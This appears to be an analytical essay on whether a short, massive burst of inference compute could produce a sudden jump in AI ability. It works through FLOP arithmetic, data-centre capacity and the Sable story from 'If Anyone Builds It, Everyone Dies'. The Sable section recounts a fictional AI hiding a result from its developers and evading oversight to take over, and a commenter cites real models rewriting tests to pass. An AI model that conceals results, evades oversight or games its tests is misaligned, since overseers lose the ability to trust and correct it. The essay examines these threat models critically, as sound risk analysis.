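# Temporary bursts of compute and the intelligence explosion argument

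## What a burst of compute is and what is claimed for it

A burst of compute is a short period in which one AI system gets far more computing power than it normally has for a task. Companies that sell access to AI choose to divide their chips among many users, so each request gets a small share. The owner of a data centre could instead stop serving customers for a night and put every chip to work on one problem. Some people who write about AI risk expect that a system could then do things it could not do the day before, and some of them expect part of the gain to last after the burst ends.

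Compute here means the amount of calculation done, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

### Training a model and running it

Most of these systems are language models. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text. Software splits the text into tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word. The model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then the software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. When a model "thinks" for a long time before answering, it repeats this loop thousands or millions of times.

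Training sets a model's weights. In the main phase, the training software feeds the model existing text, compares the predicted next token with the real one, works out how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Ordinary use involves only the forward pass, the calculation from text to next token, which uses the weights but doesn't change them. A model that has produced ten million tokens on a problem therefore has the same weights it started with, but more text to work from.

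According to *SoftModel* (2026), model weights are almost always "updated in training, then held constant in service". Companies do revise models after release, but centrally. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the interval between revisions at weeks to months, with no update after each conversation.

Training compute is the compute used to set a model's weights. Run-time compute, which papers usually call inference compute or test-time compute, is the compute used to run the finished model. In the basic case, a burst is a temporary increase in run-time compute.

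### What a token costs

Most of the arithmetic uses two estimates. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and generating one token with the trained model takes about 2N FLOP.

Both go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives 2N operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many because, as the derivation in *CWM* (2025) shows, it has to compute how the error changes with both the weights and the inputs to each layer. That adds 4N, so training takes 6N operations per token. N counts only active weights. Many current models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and the rest require no arithmetic.

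Suppose a model with one trillion active weights is trained on 20 trillion tokens. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) describes this ratio of 20 tokens per weight as the "sweet spot" for efficient training. Training takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The LessWrong post *model size scaling in 2023 2031* estimates about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the biggest models of 2026, roughly ten times as much.

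The same 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could instead be used to run the model. At 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, that would generate 60 trillion tokens. If an ordinary task gets a million tokens, this is enough for 60 million tasks, or for a single task with 60 million times the usual number of tokens. Because 6ND divided by 2N is 3D, the compute used to train a model can always generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever its size. Sardana and colleagues show that a company expecting heavy use should train a smaller model on more data than would be optimal for training alone. By this arithmetic, such a company could generate even more tokens by using the same amount of compute as it spent on training.

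The 2N estimate leaves out attention, the operation in which the model compares the current token with the earlier ones at each step. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, so the omission matters for long tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, ignored attention because it typically made up less than a tenth of the total. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, attention takes as much compute as the 2N term once the number of tokens in the text reaches twelve times the model's width, meaning how many numbers the model holds for each token at each layer. For an illustrative width of 25,000, that happens at 300,000 tokens. A task that kept a million tokens in one unbroken text would then take a little over four times as much compute as the simple estimate, and the number of tasks would fall from 60 million to about 14 million.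 Designers can use forms of attention that need less compute and can split the work into shorter stretches, so the true figure for a given system lies somewhere between those two, and the order of magnitude doesn't change by much.

A model's lifetime compute is the sum of what it uses in training and in inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) writes this total as 6ND plus 2N times the number of tasks times the tokens per task, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the tokens per task can nearly double the total if the model performs millions or billions of tasks, but makes no visible difference if it performs only one. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, concludes that a developer with a single question could let the model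 generate trillions of tokens before the total rose noticeably. Each task ordinarily gets a small compute budget because so many tasks share the chips, which leaves room for a burst on a single task.

### How this differs from an intelligence explosion

The older argument for a sudden jump in machine ability comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that people would never have to invent anything else after the first such machine, as long as it was "docile enough" to explain to them how they could control it. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper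 quote this condition in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but many others leave it out.

Good's argument relies on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. Each cycle takes time because a better design has to become a working system before it can help with further improvements. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the main delay in the software version of the loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model, though smaller adjustments to an existing model are much faster.

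In the burst argument, the jump in ability comes from running an existing model, with its weights unchanged, on a whole cluster devoted to one task. This doesn't require a self-improvement loop. Self-improvement may follow if the system uses its temporary ability to make something lasting, but that second step needs its own support. An intelligence explosion loses momentum if each round of AI research gets harder faster than the researchers get better, whereas a burst falls short if performance stops rising with compute before the available budget is used up. Growth models of AI progress try to answer the first question, whether research difficulty outpaces the researchers' improvement.

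Critics and defenders do confuse a burst of compute with an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story about a fictional AI called Sable that makes its decisive advance in one overnight run. In *More Was Possible*, Collier criticised the book for relying on fast takeoff, a sharp rise from below human level to far above it, without defending the idea. A reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, pointed out that the story begins with a new scaling law and contains nothing like an intelligence explosion until the AI already controls the planet. Collier then gave up the phrase but maintained that the story still needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between Sable and earlier systems. That seems right as far as it goes, because without a feedback loop in the early part of the story, the concentrated compute has to account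 for the jump.

### Three claims

People who argue from bursts tend to slide between three claims of very different strength.

The weak claim is that a system does better on a task when it has more compute for it. This is well established for many tasks. *More compute, more capability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends describing a system's ability as a curve of performance against run-time compute, because any single score depends on where the testers stopped. If performance is still rising at that point, the score is only a lower bound. The weak claim has exceptions, such as HealthBench, a test of medical answers on which every model AISI tried levelled off within the usual budget. But the claim has become truer over time. In earlier work on cyber tasks, AISI noted that many models used to level off quickly because they lost track of their progress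 or failed to recover from mistakes, and that since November 2025 newer models have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

The middle claim is that a burst does more than improve a system's score and gives it abilities it lacks at its ordinary budget. There are modest examples of this. AISI built a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model the institute tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

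How much such a case proves depends on why the smaller budget failed. AISI also found that the compute a system needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. On that reading, the extra tokens let the system continue work it could already do, without needing new abilities. Arguments for a sudden jump usually depend on the system having ideas, or finding plans, of a kind that no ordinary run produces.

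Forethought's essay on inference scaling comes closer to that version. It suggests that if a developer raised run-time compute by a factor of 100,000 on a few important tasks, the system might "suddenly operate at the level of a new tier of model". Its rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in run-time compute is worth about a fivefold increase in training compute, so a factor of 100,000 would match about 3,000 times more training. But the rule summarises trade-offs over much smaller ranges, and the essay warns that many ways of using extra run-time compute reach a point where adding more no longer improves results. If that happened at 1,000 times the ordinary amount of compute, a developer would waste most of a 100,000-fold burst.

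The strong claim is that a burst starts a lasting or self-reinforcing change. A change lasts if the system, back on its ordinary compute budget, is better than it was before the burst. It reinforces itself if it also makes the next improvement easier to get. Forethought describes a procedure that might do both. A developer runs a model with a great deal of compute, trains a successor to give the resulting answers directly (a step called distillation), and then runs the successor with a great deal of compute too. Forethought regards repeating this cycle as arguably a form of recursive self-improvement, which connects the burst argument to Good's. Forethought also says that nobody knows whether the procedure would work for language models. It might stall early, take too long per step, or need a larger model for each round.

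Evidence for one claim gives little support to the next. A curve that rises smoothly with compute supports the weak claim, but there may be no new kind of ability anywhere along it. An impressive result from a burst supports the middle claim, but the system may be as limited as before after the burst ends. The strong claim could be true even if the middle one is false, since small gains can add up if a developer keeps them all and repeats the cycle often enough.

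A burst can also matter a good deal without changing the system, because a proof or a software flaw found overnight is still known after the burst ends. The middle claim is enough to support a worry about what an AI might do in a single night, but an argument that the night begins a runaway process needs the strong claim.

### What counts as the same system

The middle claim compares a system with itself, so it matters what counts as part of the system. A working AI system includes more than the model's weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI systems learn over time, distinguishes ability stored in the weights from ability stored in the software around the model. That software can include memory that carries over between sessions, a library of reusable routines the model has written for itself, and rules for how it should go about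 its work. Any of these can improve while the weights stay frozen, but most ways of spending extra compute on a question improve none of them. According to the survey, search and repeated sampling can produce a better answer to one query but usually leave the system unchanged afterwards.

During a burst, the system can therefore differ from its ordinary state in its weights, its memory (including saved notes and routines) and its compute budget. In the simplest burst, only the budget differs. The system is then like a chess player who has a week for a move instead of a minute, and its performance returns to normal when the burst ends.

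If the system's memory survives the burst, it is less clear whether the system has gained a lasting ability. Suppose it uses a burst to find a difficult proof and saves it. The next day, on an ordinary compute budget, it can reproduce the proof in a few thousand tokens. By one standard this is a new ability, but by a stricter standard it is only a saved answer unless the notes also help with problems the system has not seen. If the developer or the system itself changes the weights during the run, the model at the end is a different one, and calling it "the same system with more compute" leaves out the most important change.

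The ordinary budget is also an unreliable baseline, because the operator sets it and a system can get around it by saving notes. A system that works on a problem for a million tokens a day and reads its notes each morning will have used about 60 million tokens on the problem after two months, without ever having a burst. Chance also complicates the comparison. A system that solves a problem in one out of a hundred ordinary attempts does not strictly lack the ability, but a burst that allowed a thousand attempts would make the ability look newly acquired.

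A fair test of the middle claim would start both runs from the same weights and memory, change only the budget, and include enough attempts at the ordinary budget to show that success there is absent rather than rare. To test the strong claim, the operator would also keep whatever the burst left behind, return the budget to normal, and give the system problems that were not part of the run.

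## The sixteen-hour run in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The best-known version of the burst argument comes from a fictional story in the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that building an AI much smarter than people would end in human extinction, and Soares is its president. In the story, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and eventually kills everyone. The burst comes at the start and lasts one night.

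To test its new model, Sable, the company Galvanic has it work on a large set of hard mathematical problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. According to the plot summary in Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025), the company plans to use the results for publicity and then release a much weaker model to consumers instead. By morning Sable has solved a few of the problems. It could also have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but it holds that result back. In the story, Sable has also formed its own aims overnight, and it evades the company's oversight to pursue them.

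### What Galvanic has invented

Sable differs from the models of 2025 in three ways. AI in Context, which made a video version of the story, quotes the passages that describe these differences in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Sable has a long-term memory closer to a person's, so it can remember what it learns. An ordinary model can use what it worked out in the first hour during the sixteenth only if that work is still in the text or in saved notes. Sable's memory removes or at least loosens this limit.

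The second advance is that Sable does most of its reasoning in vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. People in the field call this "neuralese". An ordinary model also calculates with vectors, but it passes only a single token from each step to the next. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits of information. One of Sable's vectors has 16,384 numbers, which take up about 262,000 bits when stored at 16 bits each. That is an upper limit, and nobody knows how much useful thought a trained model would fit into a vector, but the difference explains why someone might expect a gain from reasoning in vectors.

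The story depends most on the third advance. Galvanic's scientists have found a "parallel scaling law", meaning that Sable performs better the more machines it runs on at once. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn", rather than 200,000 people talking to each other. This is a stronger assumption than the familiar assumption that more compute helps. A system can use extra compute to think for longer, with each step building on the last, or to do more things at the same time. Sixteen hours leaves little time for the first, so Sable has to use nearly all of its extra compute for the second.

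### A trillion vectors

Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable a speed of a hundred vectors per second. For their total to come out, that has to be the speed on each GPU. Sixteen hours is 57,600 seconds, so the count is

100 × 200,000 × 57,600 = 1.152 × 10^12,

or about 1.15 trillion vectors. They call this "over 1 trillion" and add that a person who thought one word per vector, at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day, would need fourteen thousand years. Such a person would get through 192,000 words a day and about 70 million a year. A round trillion would take 14,300 years, so that is evidently the number they used. The full 1.15 trillion would take about 16,400.

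These figures don't measure how much of the thinking happens in sequence. If each GPU produces one chain of vectors, each chain is 5.76 million vectors long after sixteen hours, and the same person would need thirty days to do that much thinking. Sable's run then consists of 200,000 such chains, produced in parallel. The parallel scaling law determines whether they amount to one mind thinking for 16,400 years or 200,000 people thinking for a month each.

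If Sable had a trillion active weights and each vector took as much calculation as a token, the run would need 2 × 10^12 × 1.15 × 10^12 = 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 2% of the compute needed to train a model of that size on 20 trillion tokens, so a company that can train such a model can afford the run. It is also more than a million times the compute used for an ordinary task of a million tokens, and it is doubtful what the model could do with that much.

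### Four premises

Without the characters and the plot, the story rests on four premises, and each of them can be false while the others are true.

The scenario requires Galvanic to be able to put the whole cluster behind one mind. Letting every new vector draw on all the earlier ones, as attention does in a language model, would take too much compute. In a model whose attention takes as much compute as everything else at 300,000 tokens, attention over 1.15 trillion would take nearly four million times as much as everything else. So the 200,000 parts of Sable can't all read everything the others think. They have to pass on summaries or store what they learn somewhere, and a good deal gets lost unless Galvanic has invented something very clever. An experimenter could test this premise on a small scale by holding total compute fixed and changing only the arrangement, for instance by comparing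 one GPU for 64 hours with 64 GPUs for one hour. If the two do equally well on hard problems, the work can be divided without loss. Present systems that work in parallel mostly make separate attempts and combine the results, which is closer to the 200,000 people than to the single mind.

The story also depends on performance continuing to rise with compute from a million tokens to 1.15 trillion, which is about twenty doublings. The newer models in AISI's cyber tests made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than before, which is between three and six doublings. A curve that rises steadily over six doublings may well go on rising, but the story depends on it rising over fourteen more, without the system starting to repeat ideas. A researcher can check this premise by extending the curve one doubling at a time, though each check takes twice as much compute as the last.

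Galvanic asked Sable to do mathematics, but during the night Sable also develops a better way of thinking and workable plans for dealing with people and computer systems. In the passages that AI in Context quotes, Sable's thoughts about how to think accumulate until it reasons in new concepts, much as science replaced folk theories with different ideas and not just different words. This requires ability gained on one kind of problem to carry over to others. Mathematics is a good use of extra compute because a system can often check its own steps. Sixteen hours inside a data centre gives it no similar way to check a plan that depends on how a stranger will react. An experimenter could test whether ability carries over by interrupting a long run on mathematics, letting the system keep its memory, and giving it unrelated tasks to see whether it does better than it did at the start.

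Finally, what Sable gained during the run has to carry over to its successors, because Galvanic plans to switch the big version off and sell a small one. In the story, Sable has its memory, and the company plans to train it further the next day on the answers it gave. Later Galvanic also distils Sable into a smaller model, as it does with all its successful models. Real developers use versions of some of these methods, but that doesn't establish how much the methods preserve. A few proofs are easy to pass on, but the strong claim about bursts requires passing on the better way of thinking that produced them, which is harder.

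The first two premises determine how large the jump can be. If they hold and the third fails, Galvanic gets some excellent mathematics from an otherwise familiar model. If only the fourth fails, Sable is dangerous while the chips are running, and Galvanic has a good chance of ending the danger by switching them off in the morning.

### Alexander's objection to parallel scaling

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, liked the book but thought the parallel scaling technique was a *deus ex machina*. He doesn't think anything like it exists, though he says he isn't an expert and doesn't find it especially implausible. Many people who worry about AI, including Alexander, expect several competing systems to improve over years, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect one system to go from safe to dangerous at a particular moment. The invention of parallel scaling turns the first kind of story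 into the second. Alexander complains that they seem to have invented a technology that justifies exactly the points on which they disagree with the moderates. If they think it likely, he argues, it is the crux of the disagreement and they should have spent more time defending it. If they don't, he sees no reason to include it except to rig the scenario in their favor.

Yudkowsky and Soares have published online answers to readers' questions that bear on both halves of the dilemma. *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, says they chose it because it was "plausible and easy to write". It lists other ways the story might have opened: researchers might find a breakthrough in lifelong learning, progress might stall for ten years until somebody finds a better algorithm, or AI might spread slowly through the economy without any breakthrough until the systems together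 were able to push people aside. It says their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the details of the story.

This is a reasonable defence of the book, since a story has to happen in some particular way. But it gives no evidence that a burst of compute would work as described, and the third opening doesn't include a burst.

Convenience is only part of the explanation, though. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, says that the argument doesn't require a qualitative gap between today's models and much more capable ones, but its best guess is that there is one. It points out that chimpanzee brains resemble human brains, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. It also compares two nuclear reactions, one in which each neutron produces 0.98 new neutrons on average and one in which it produces 1.02. After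 a hundred generations, the first has shrunk to about 13% of its starting size and the second has grown sevenfold.

Alexander was right that there is a real disagreement here, which parallel scaling represents. The reactor comparison also supports the case for a burst less than it first appears to. A small difference becomes a large one in a reactor because each generation of neutrons produces the next. A model with fixed weights that thinks for sixteen hours has no such process unless its early thoughts improve its later ones by a margin that doesn't shrink. Sable's memory and its thinking about how to think are supposed to provide this improvement, so the comparison assumes what a sceptic would question.

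A more practical reason to doubt that parallel scaling would surprise its inventors is that new techniques usually work badly at first. Galvanic's engineers would probably have found a version that gained a little from extra machines, fixed some of its faults, and measured it on 1,000 GPUs, then 2,000, then 4,000. The full cluster is fewer than eight doublings above 1,000, so by the time they ran it they would have had a curve to extrapolate and several weaker Sables to study. Companies do sometimes scale up by large factors once a method has worked in a small trial, and a smooth curve of test scores can still leave people unprepared for a particular new ability. The book's own precedents, AlphaGo and ChatGPT, were each more or less alone in their class when they came out. Some surprise is therefore believable, but one as large as Sable requires Galvanic to have skipped most of the measurements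 needed to establish a scaling law.

### Collier's objection and the replies

Clara Collier's remaining complaint is that the story needs a radical discontinuity, a very large jump whatever its cause. In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she describes an AI that "quite literally wakes up overnight" able and willing to carry out a plan no earlier system could have managed. If that happens, people can learn little about that AI by studying today's models. Collier writes in her review that this belief separates Yudkowsky and Soares from most AI safety researchers, who expect future systems to resemble present ones enough for current work to be useful.

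One commenter replied that the difference between Sable's behavior during the run and before it is only "a matter of degree". On this view, Sable has always generated possible solutions to a problem until one worked, and the run lets it try far more of them. The commenter pointed to recent models that rewrote the tests they were meant to pass, and expects models with the same habits and more compute to get around larger obstacles.

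Collier replied that the authors were being inconsistent. If Sable's abilities are only a stronger form of behaviour already seen in 2025, she asked, why wouldn't the lessons people drew from that behaviour help to contain it? This seems to me the best point in the exchange, but it isn't conclusive.

A difference of degree can still defeat a precaution, just as a slightly higher flood can go over a wall that held back the last one. The lessons of earlier floods remain true and useful, but people can't tell from them whether the wall is high enough.

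Max Harms, who wrote the essay and works at the authors' institute, holds roughly this view. He thinks current safety research is relevant but insufficient. Gradual progress helps only if the methods that work on one system still work on the next, and he sees no guarantee of that even when the step between them is small. He compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid, where engineers would have a lot of relevant experience but only one attempt.

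Another commenter argued that real model generations combine advances of about the same size as the three inventions. The commenter says that between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI began training its models with tools such as web search and a Python interpreter, trained them to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, and used a larger, slower model to produce training data where earlier models were weakest. The commenter guesses that these changes were first combined in one big training run with little supervision. The comparison treats several releases as a single step, which makes the step look bigger, and the commenter accepts that reality will probably be somewhat smoother than the story. The comparison is still a fair answer to anyone who finds three inventions in one model absurd. It is weaker as a defense of the burst, because these were changes to how OpenAI trained its models.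 A precedent for the burst would be a finished model that gained as much from one enormous run.

The two sides ended up closer than they began. The commenter who defended the three inventions agreed that carrying out such a plan is a new capability for Sable, and in some sense a discontinuous one. Collier allowed that the book's case may be plausible without a radical break. She objects that the book presents disaster as certain, and one reply in the thread accepted that it doesn't prove this.

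She also suggested that some tasks may not depend mainly on thinking, a doubt that applies to any burst, sudden or not. The biologists she had asked were very sceptical that an AI could do the bioengineering in such stories without many rounds of slow physical experiments. If they are right, a trillion vectors of thought would help the system design the experiments, but it would still have to wait for the results. This would limit the third premise even for a system with perfectly general intelligence.

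Harms's main defence is that the new scaling law "isn't load-bearing" for the book. He says Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately left an intelligence explosion out of the takeover to show that their argument works without one. Given the other openings they list, he is probably right about the book. But his defence makes Sable a weaker reason to fear bursts, because if parallel scaling is optional, Yudkowsky and Soares had no need to argue for it, and they mostly didn't.

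### Slower, faster and simpler versions

If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that the authors chose an unusually slow and easy-to-follow story from the scenarios they found plausible. In the faster version, Galvanic would have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Sable would have easily reached superintelligence, and the plot could have gone from the opening of the seventh chapter straight to the ninth.

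This doesn't really answer Collier, because a slow story can still contain an abrupt jump. The authors are describing the months after the burst, when Sable gathers resources step by step, while Collier's objection is to the burst itself.

*Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls the carelessness of Galvanic, and of humanity at large, one of the weakest points in the story. It says the company could have avoided the run by declining to wire together so many GPUs, but predicts that real companies will be even more careless. Whether or not that forecast is right, somebody decides the size of a burst beforehand, which isn't true of most ways AI systems improve.

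AI in Context's 40-minute video retelling changes parts of the story that matter for the premises. Its Sable reasons in tokens, runs as many separate copies, and has neither the special memory nor the parallel scaling law. The makers wanted Sable to be closer to a scaled-up version of current language models, and partly wanted a simpler plot. They say a risky situation might not need any major breakthrough in how AI systems are built, and that they aren't criticising the book's choices.

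If the copies are not a single mind, Alexander's complaint about an invented technology no longer applies, since companies run many copies of a model every day. But this change also removes the reason to expect the copies to achieve together what none could achieve alone. They now have to divide the problem, notice which of them has made progress, and tell the others in words. Making 200,000 attempts helps a great deal when one lucky idea is enough and a checker can recognise it, but it may be little better than making one when the problem needs a year of consecutive thought.

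The video also has Sable adjust its own weights, whereas in the book the company's own training carries the effects of the run forward. This makes a lasting gain easier to explain, but it means the jump no longer comes from compute alone.

80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page of references for the video, lists a real precedent for most of the story's main elements. For the single run that yielded huge progress, it cites an analysis of how OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, did on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI. Such results bear on the second premise, that performance rises with compute. They can't show that 200,000 copies would think as one, or that a system that improved at puzzles overnight would also have improved at anything else.

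## How large a burst could be

Sable's 200,000 GPUs would make a mid-sized cluster at the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines this unit by the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 GPU at 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many of these operations per second counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

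A million H100-equivalents is a reasonable round figure for the largest single site. In May 2026 the largest, Meta's Prometheus, had about 760,000. Epoch AI projected that Prometheus, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Abilene site would each reach a million or slightly more by November. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first by electrical power in November, at 1,037 megawatts. These are estimates, and about one in five of the power figures is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

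A developer's whole fleet is larger because it covers many sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind at 1.58 million and Anthropic at 1.19 million. OpenAI's total had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected about the same growth for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, which would bring OpenAI to around 7 million. That is a generous estimate of what OpenAI could use in a burst, because some of it may be capacity that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's models to their own customers, which OpenAI couldn't take over for a night.

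### From chips to a ratio

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, but real workloads fall far short of the peak. To convert compute into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 5 to 20% of it in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model spends most of the time generating text. A burst is similar work. At 10%, a million H100s running for sixteen hours deliver

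10^6 × 10^15 × 0.1 × 57,600 = 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

For a model with a trillion active weights, that is 2.9 trillion tokens, or about 50 per second from each chip. This is half the speed that Yudkowsky and Soares assumed for each of Sable's GPUs. If an ordinary task gets a million tokens, the burst is 2.9 million times larger. With the range of 5 to 20%, it is between 1.4 and 5.8 million times larger.

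The relative size of a burst depends much more on which ordinary task it is compared with than on how efficient the chips are. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches technology companies, describes a search through biological data in which about 950 copies of Claude used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. That project was already a small burst, so an overnight run on the largest site would be only 14,000 times as large.

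| Ordinary budget | Largest site, 16 hours | Fleet of 7 million, 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer (1,000 tokens) | 2.9 billion times | 20 billion times |
| Long task (1 million tokens) | 2.9 million times | 20 million times |
| Project with 950 agents (210 million tokens) | 14,000 times | 96,000 times |

### The same total, divided differently

When the burst ends and the developer goes back to serving customers, the chips produce another 2.9 trillion tokens in the next sixteen hours, now divided among 2.9 million separate tasks. Total compute stays the same, but the compute per task falls by a factor of millions.

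Any claim that a system is dangerous during a burst and harmless afterwards has to assume that 2.9 trillion tokens spent on one problem achieve something that the same number spread over millions of problems don't. It also has to assume that the copies of the system stay separate. If the copies that customers are using could share results and work towards a common aim, they could recreate much of the burst from their ordinary budgets.

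In an older argument, Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about the scaling of AI, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, have pointed out that training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, while running one copy takes only a few. The developer therefore has enough hardware to run a vast number of copies on the day training finishes. A society without human-level AI could gain the equivalent of a large new workforce within a day. With the figures above, a million chips could run a million copies at once, each writing 50 tokens per second. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also spoken of "millions" of copies.

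The philosopher Toby Ord corrected this argument in Forethought's essay on inference scaling. The count assumes that each copy can reach the advertised level of ability with little compute. If developers get that ability by running the model for 100 times as long on each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, which reduces the million copies to 10,000. Ord adds that the first human-level systems might then cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers and governments some time to examine them before they spread through the economy.

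Ord's correction also shrinks the burst relative to an ordinary task. If that task grows from a million tokens to 100 million, the largest site can exceed it by a factor of 29,000 instead of 2.9 million. More generally, the huge workforce and the huge burst use the same chips, so they can't both be at full size at the same time.

### Memory

To produce a token, chips have to read the model's active weights from memory, and the largest models don't fit on one chip. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026), Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who helped Microsoft train a very large model, uses prices to estimate how many chips such a model needs. The biggest model OpenAI released in early 2025 cost 15 times as much per token as the company's mainstream model. If the mainstream model fitted on a server with eight GPUs, the big one needed about 120 GPUs to answer a single request. A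 million GPUs of that kind could hold about 8,000 copies of it.

Each copy of the model can work on many texts at once, because the chips can read a weight once and apply it to the whole batch. But each text needs its own memory for the intermediate results of its earlier tokens, and this memory grows with the text's length. An operator who wants very long chains of thought therefore has to run fewer of them at once on each group of chips.

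### Communication

Chips that run one copy of a model together exchange results for every token, so they need very fast links and have to sit close together. Separate copies only need to exchange text, which takes almost no bandwidth, so Ord expects inference to spread across locations much more easily than training. Inference can probably spread across kinds of chip as well. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic already distributes its work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A burst made of separate copies could use all of a company's chips.

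A burst that is supposed to work as one mind faces a tighter limit. In Gwern, in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, the estimate is that a single data centre for training stops gaining from extra GPUs at around a million. One reason is the delay in communication, and another is Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, n chips speed up the whole job by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

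If 1% of the job has to run sequentially, the speed-up stays below 100 no matter how many chips the operator adds. A million chips can do the job half a million times faster only if the sequential share is at most about one part in a million.

### One chain of thought

A language model writes its tokens one after another, so a single chain of thought can't be divided among extra chips. At Sable's speed of 100 tokens per second, the longest chain in a sixteen-hour burst is only about six times as long as an ordinary task of a million tokens. The remaining factor of 500,000 in the 2.9-million-fold increase comes from running other chains in parallel.

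Training is easier to speed up with extra GPUs than a line of reasoning, whose steps can't run at the same time if each depends on the one before. Lockwood explains that a developer can give each copy of the model a different part of the training data and combine what the copies have learned after every step. A run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs then takes about three days on 100,000.

Gwern considers what would happen if training became sequential, which he thinks is less than 25% likely. A few dozen GPUs, or perhaps a hundred, would do all the useful work. The rest of the data centre would sit idle or run older models, because adding more GPUs to the training run would only slow it down. A model following one chain of thought already has this limit on how many GPUs it can use.

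Better hardware can speed up the chain. Gwern cites a test in which a Cerebras chip the size of a whole silicon wafer ran a 70-billion-weight model 20 times as fast as H100s. In August 2026, *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* presented OpenAI's own chip, designed to shorten the wait between tokens. At 20 times the speed, a sixteen-hour chain would reach 115 million tokens. But a company with such chips would use them for its ordinary tasks too, so a burst would have little advantage in chain length. To make one chain much longer than usual, a developer mainly needs more time, and a month is 45 times as long as a sixteen-hour night.

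### What the chips would otherwise do

A developer pays for its chips whatever they are doing, so when it uses them for a burst, it gives up the other work they could have done. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion, a little over two dollars for each dollar of compute. By Sacra's figures, it took in $17 billion in the third quarter and spent $9.9 billion on compute. At that rate, sixteen hours of the company's entire compute cost about $71 million, and sixteen hours of revenue are $123 million. Subscribers would still owe their monthly fees, so turning all customers away for sixteen hours would directly lose the company something closer to $100 million.

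Anthropic could afford that once. Losing customers would hurt it more, because many of them also use OpenAI's models and can move their work there within hours. If a burst lasted a month, the company would lose more than $5 billion in sales and probably many customers permanently.

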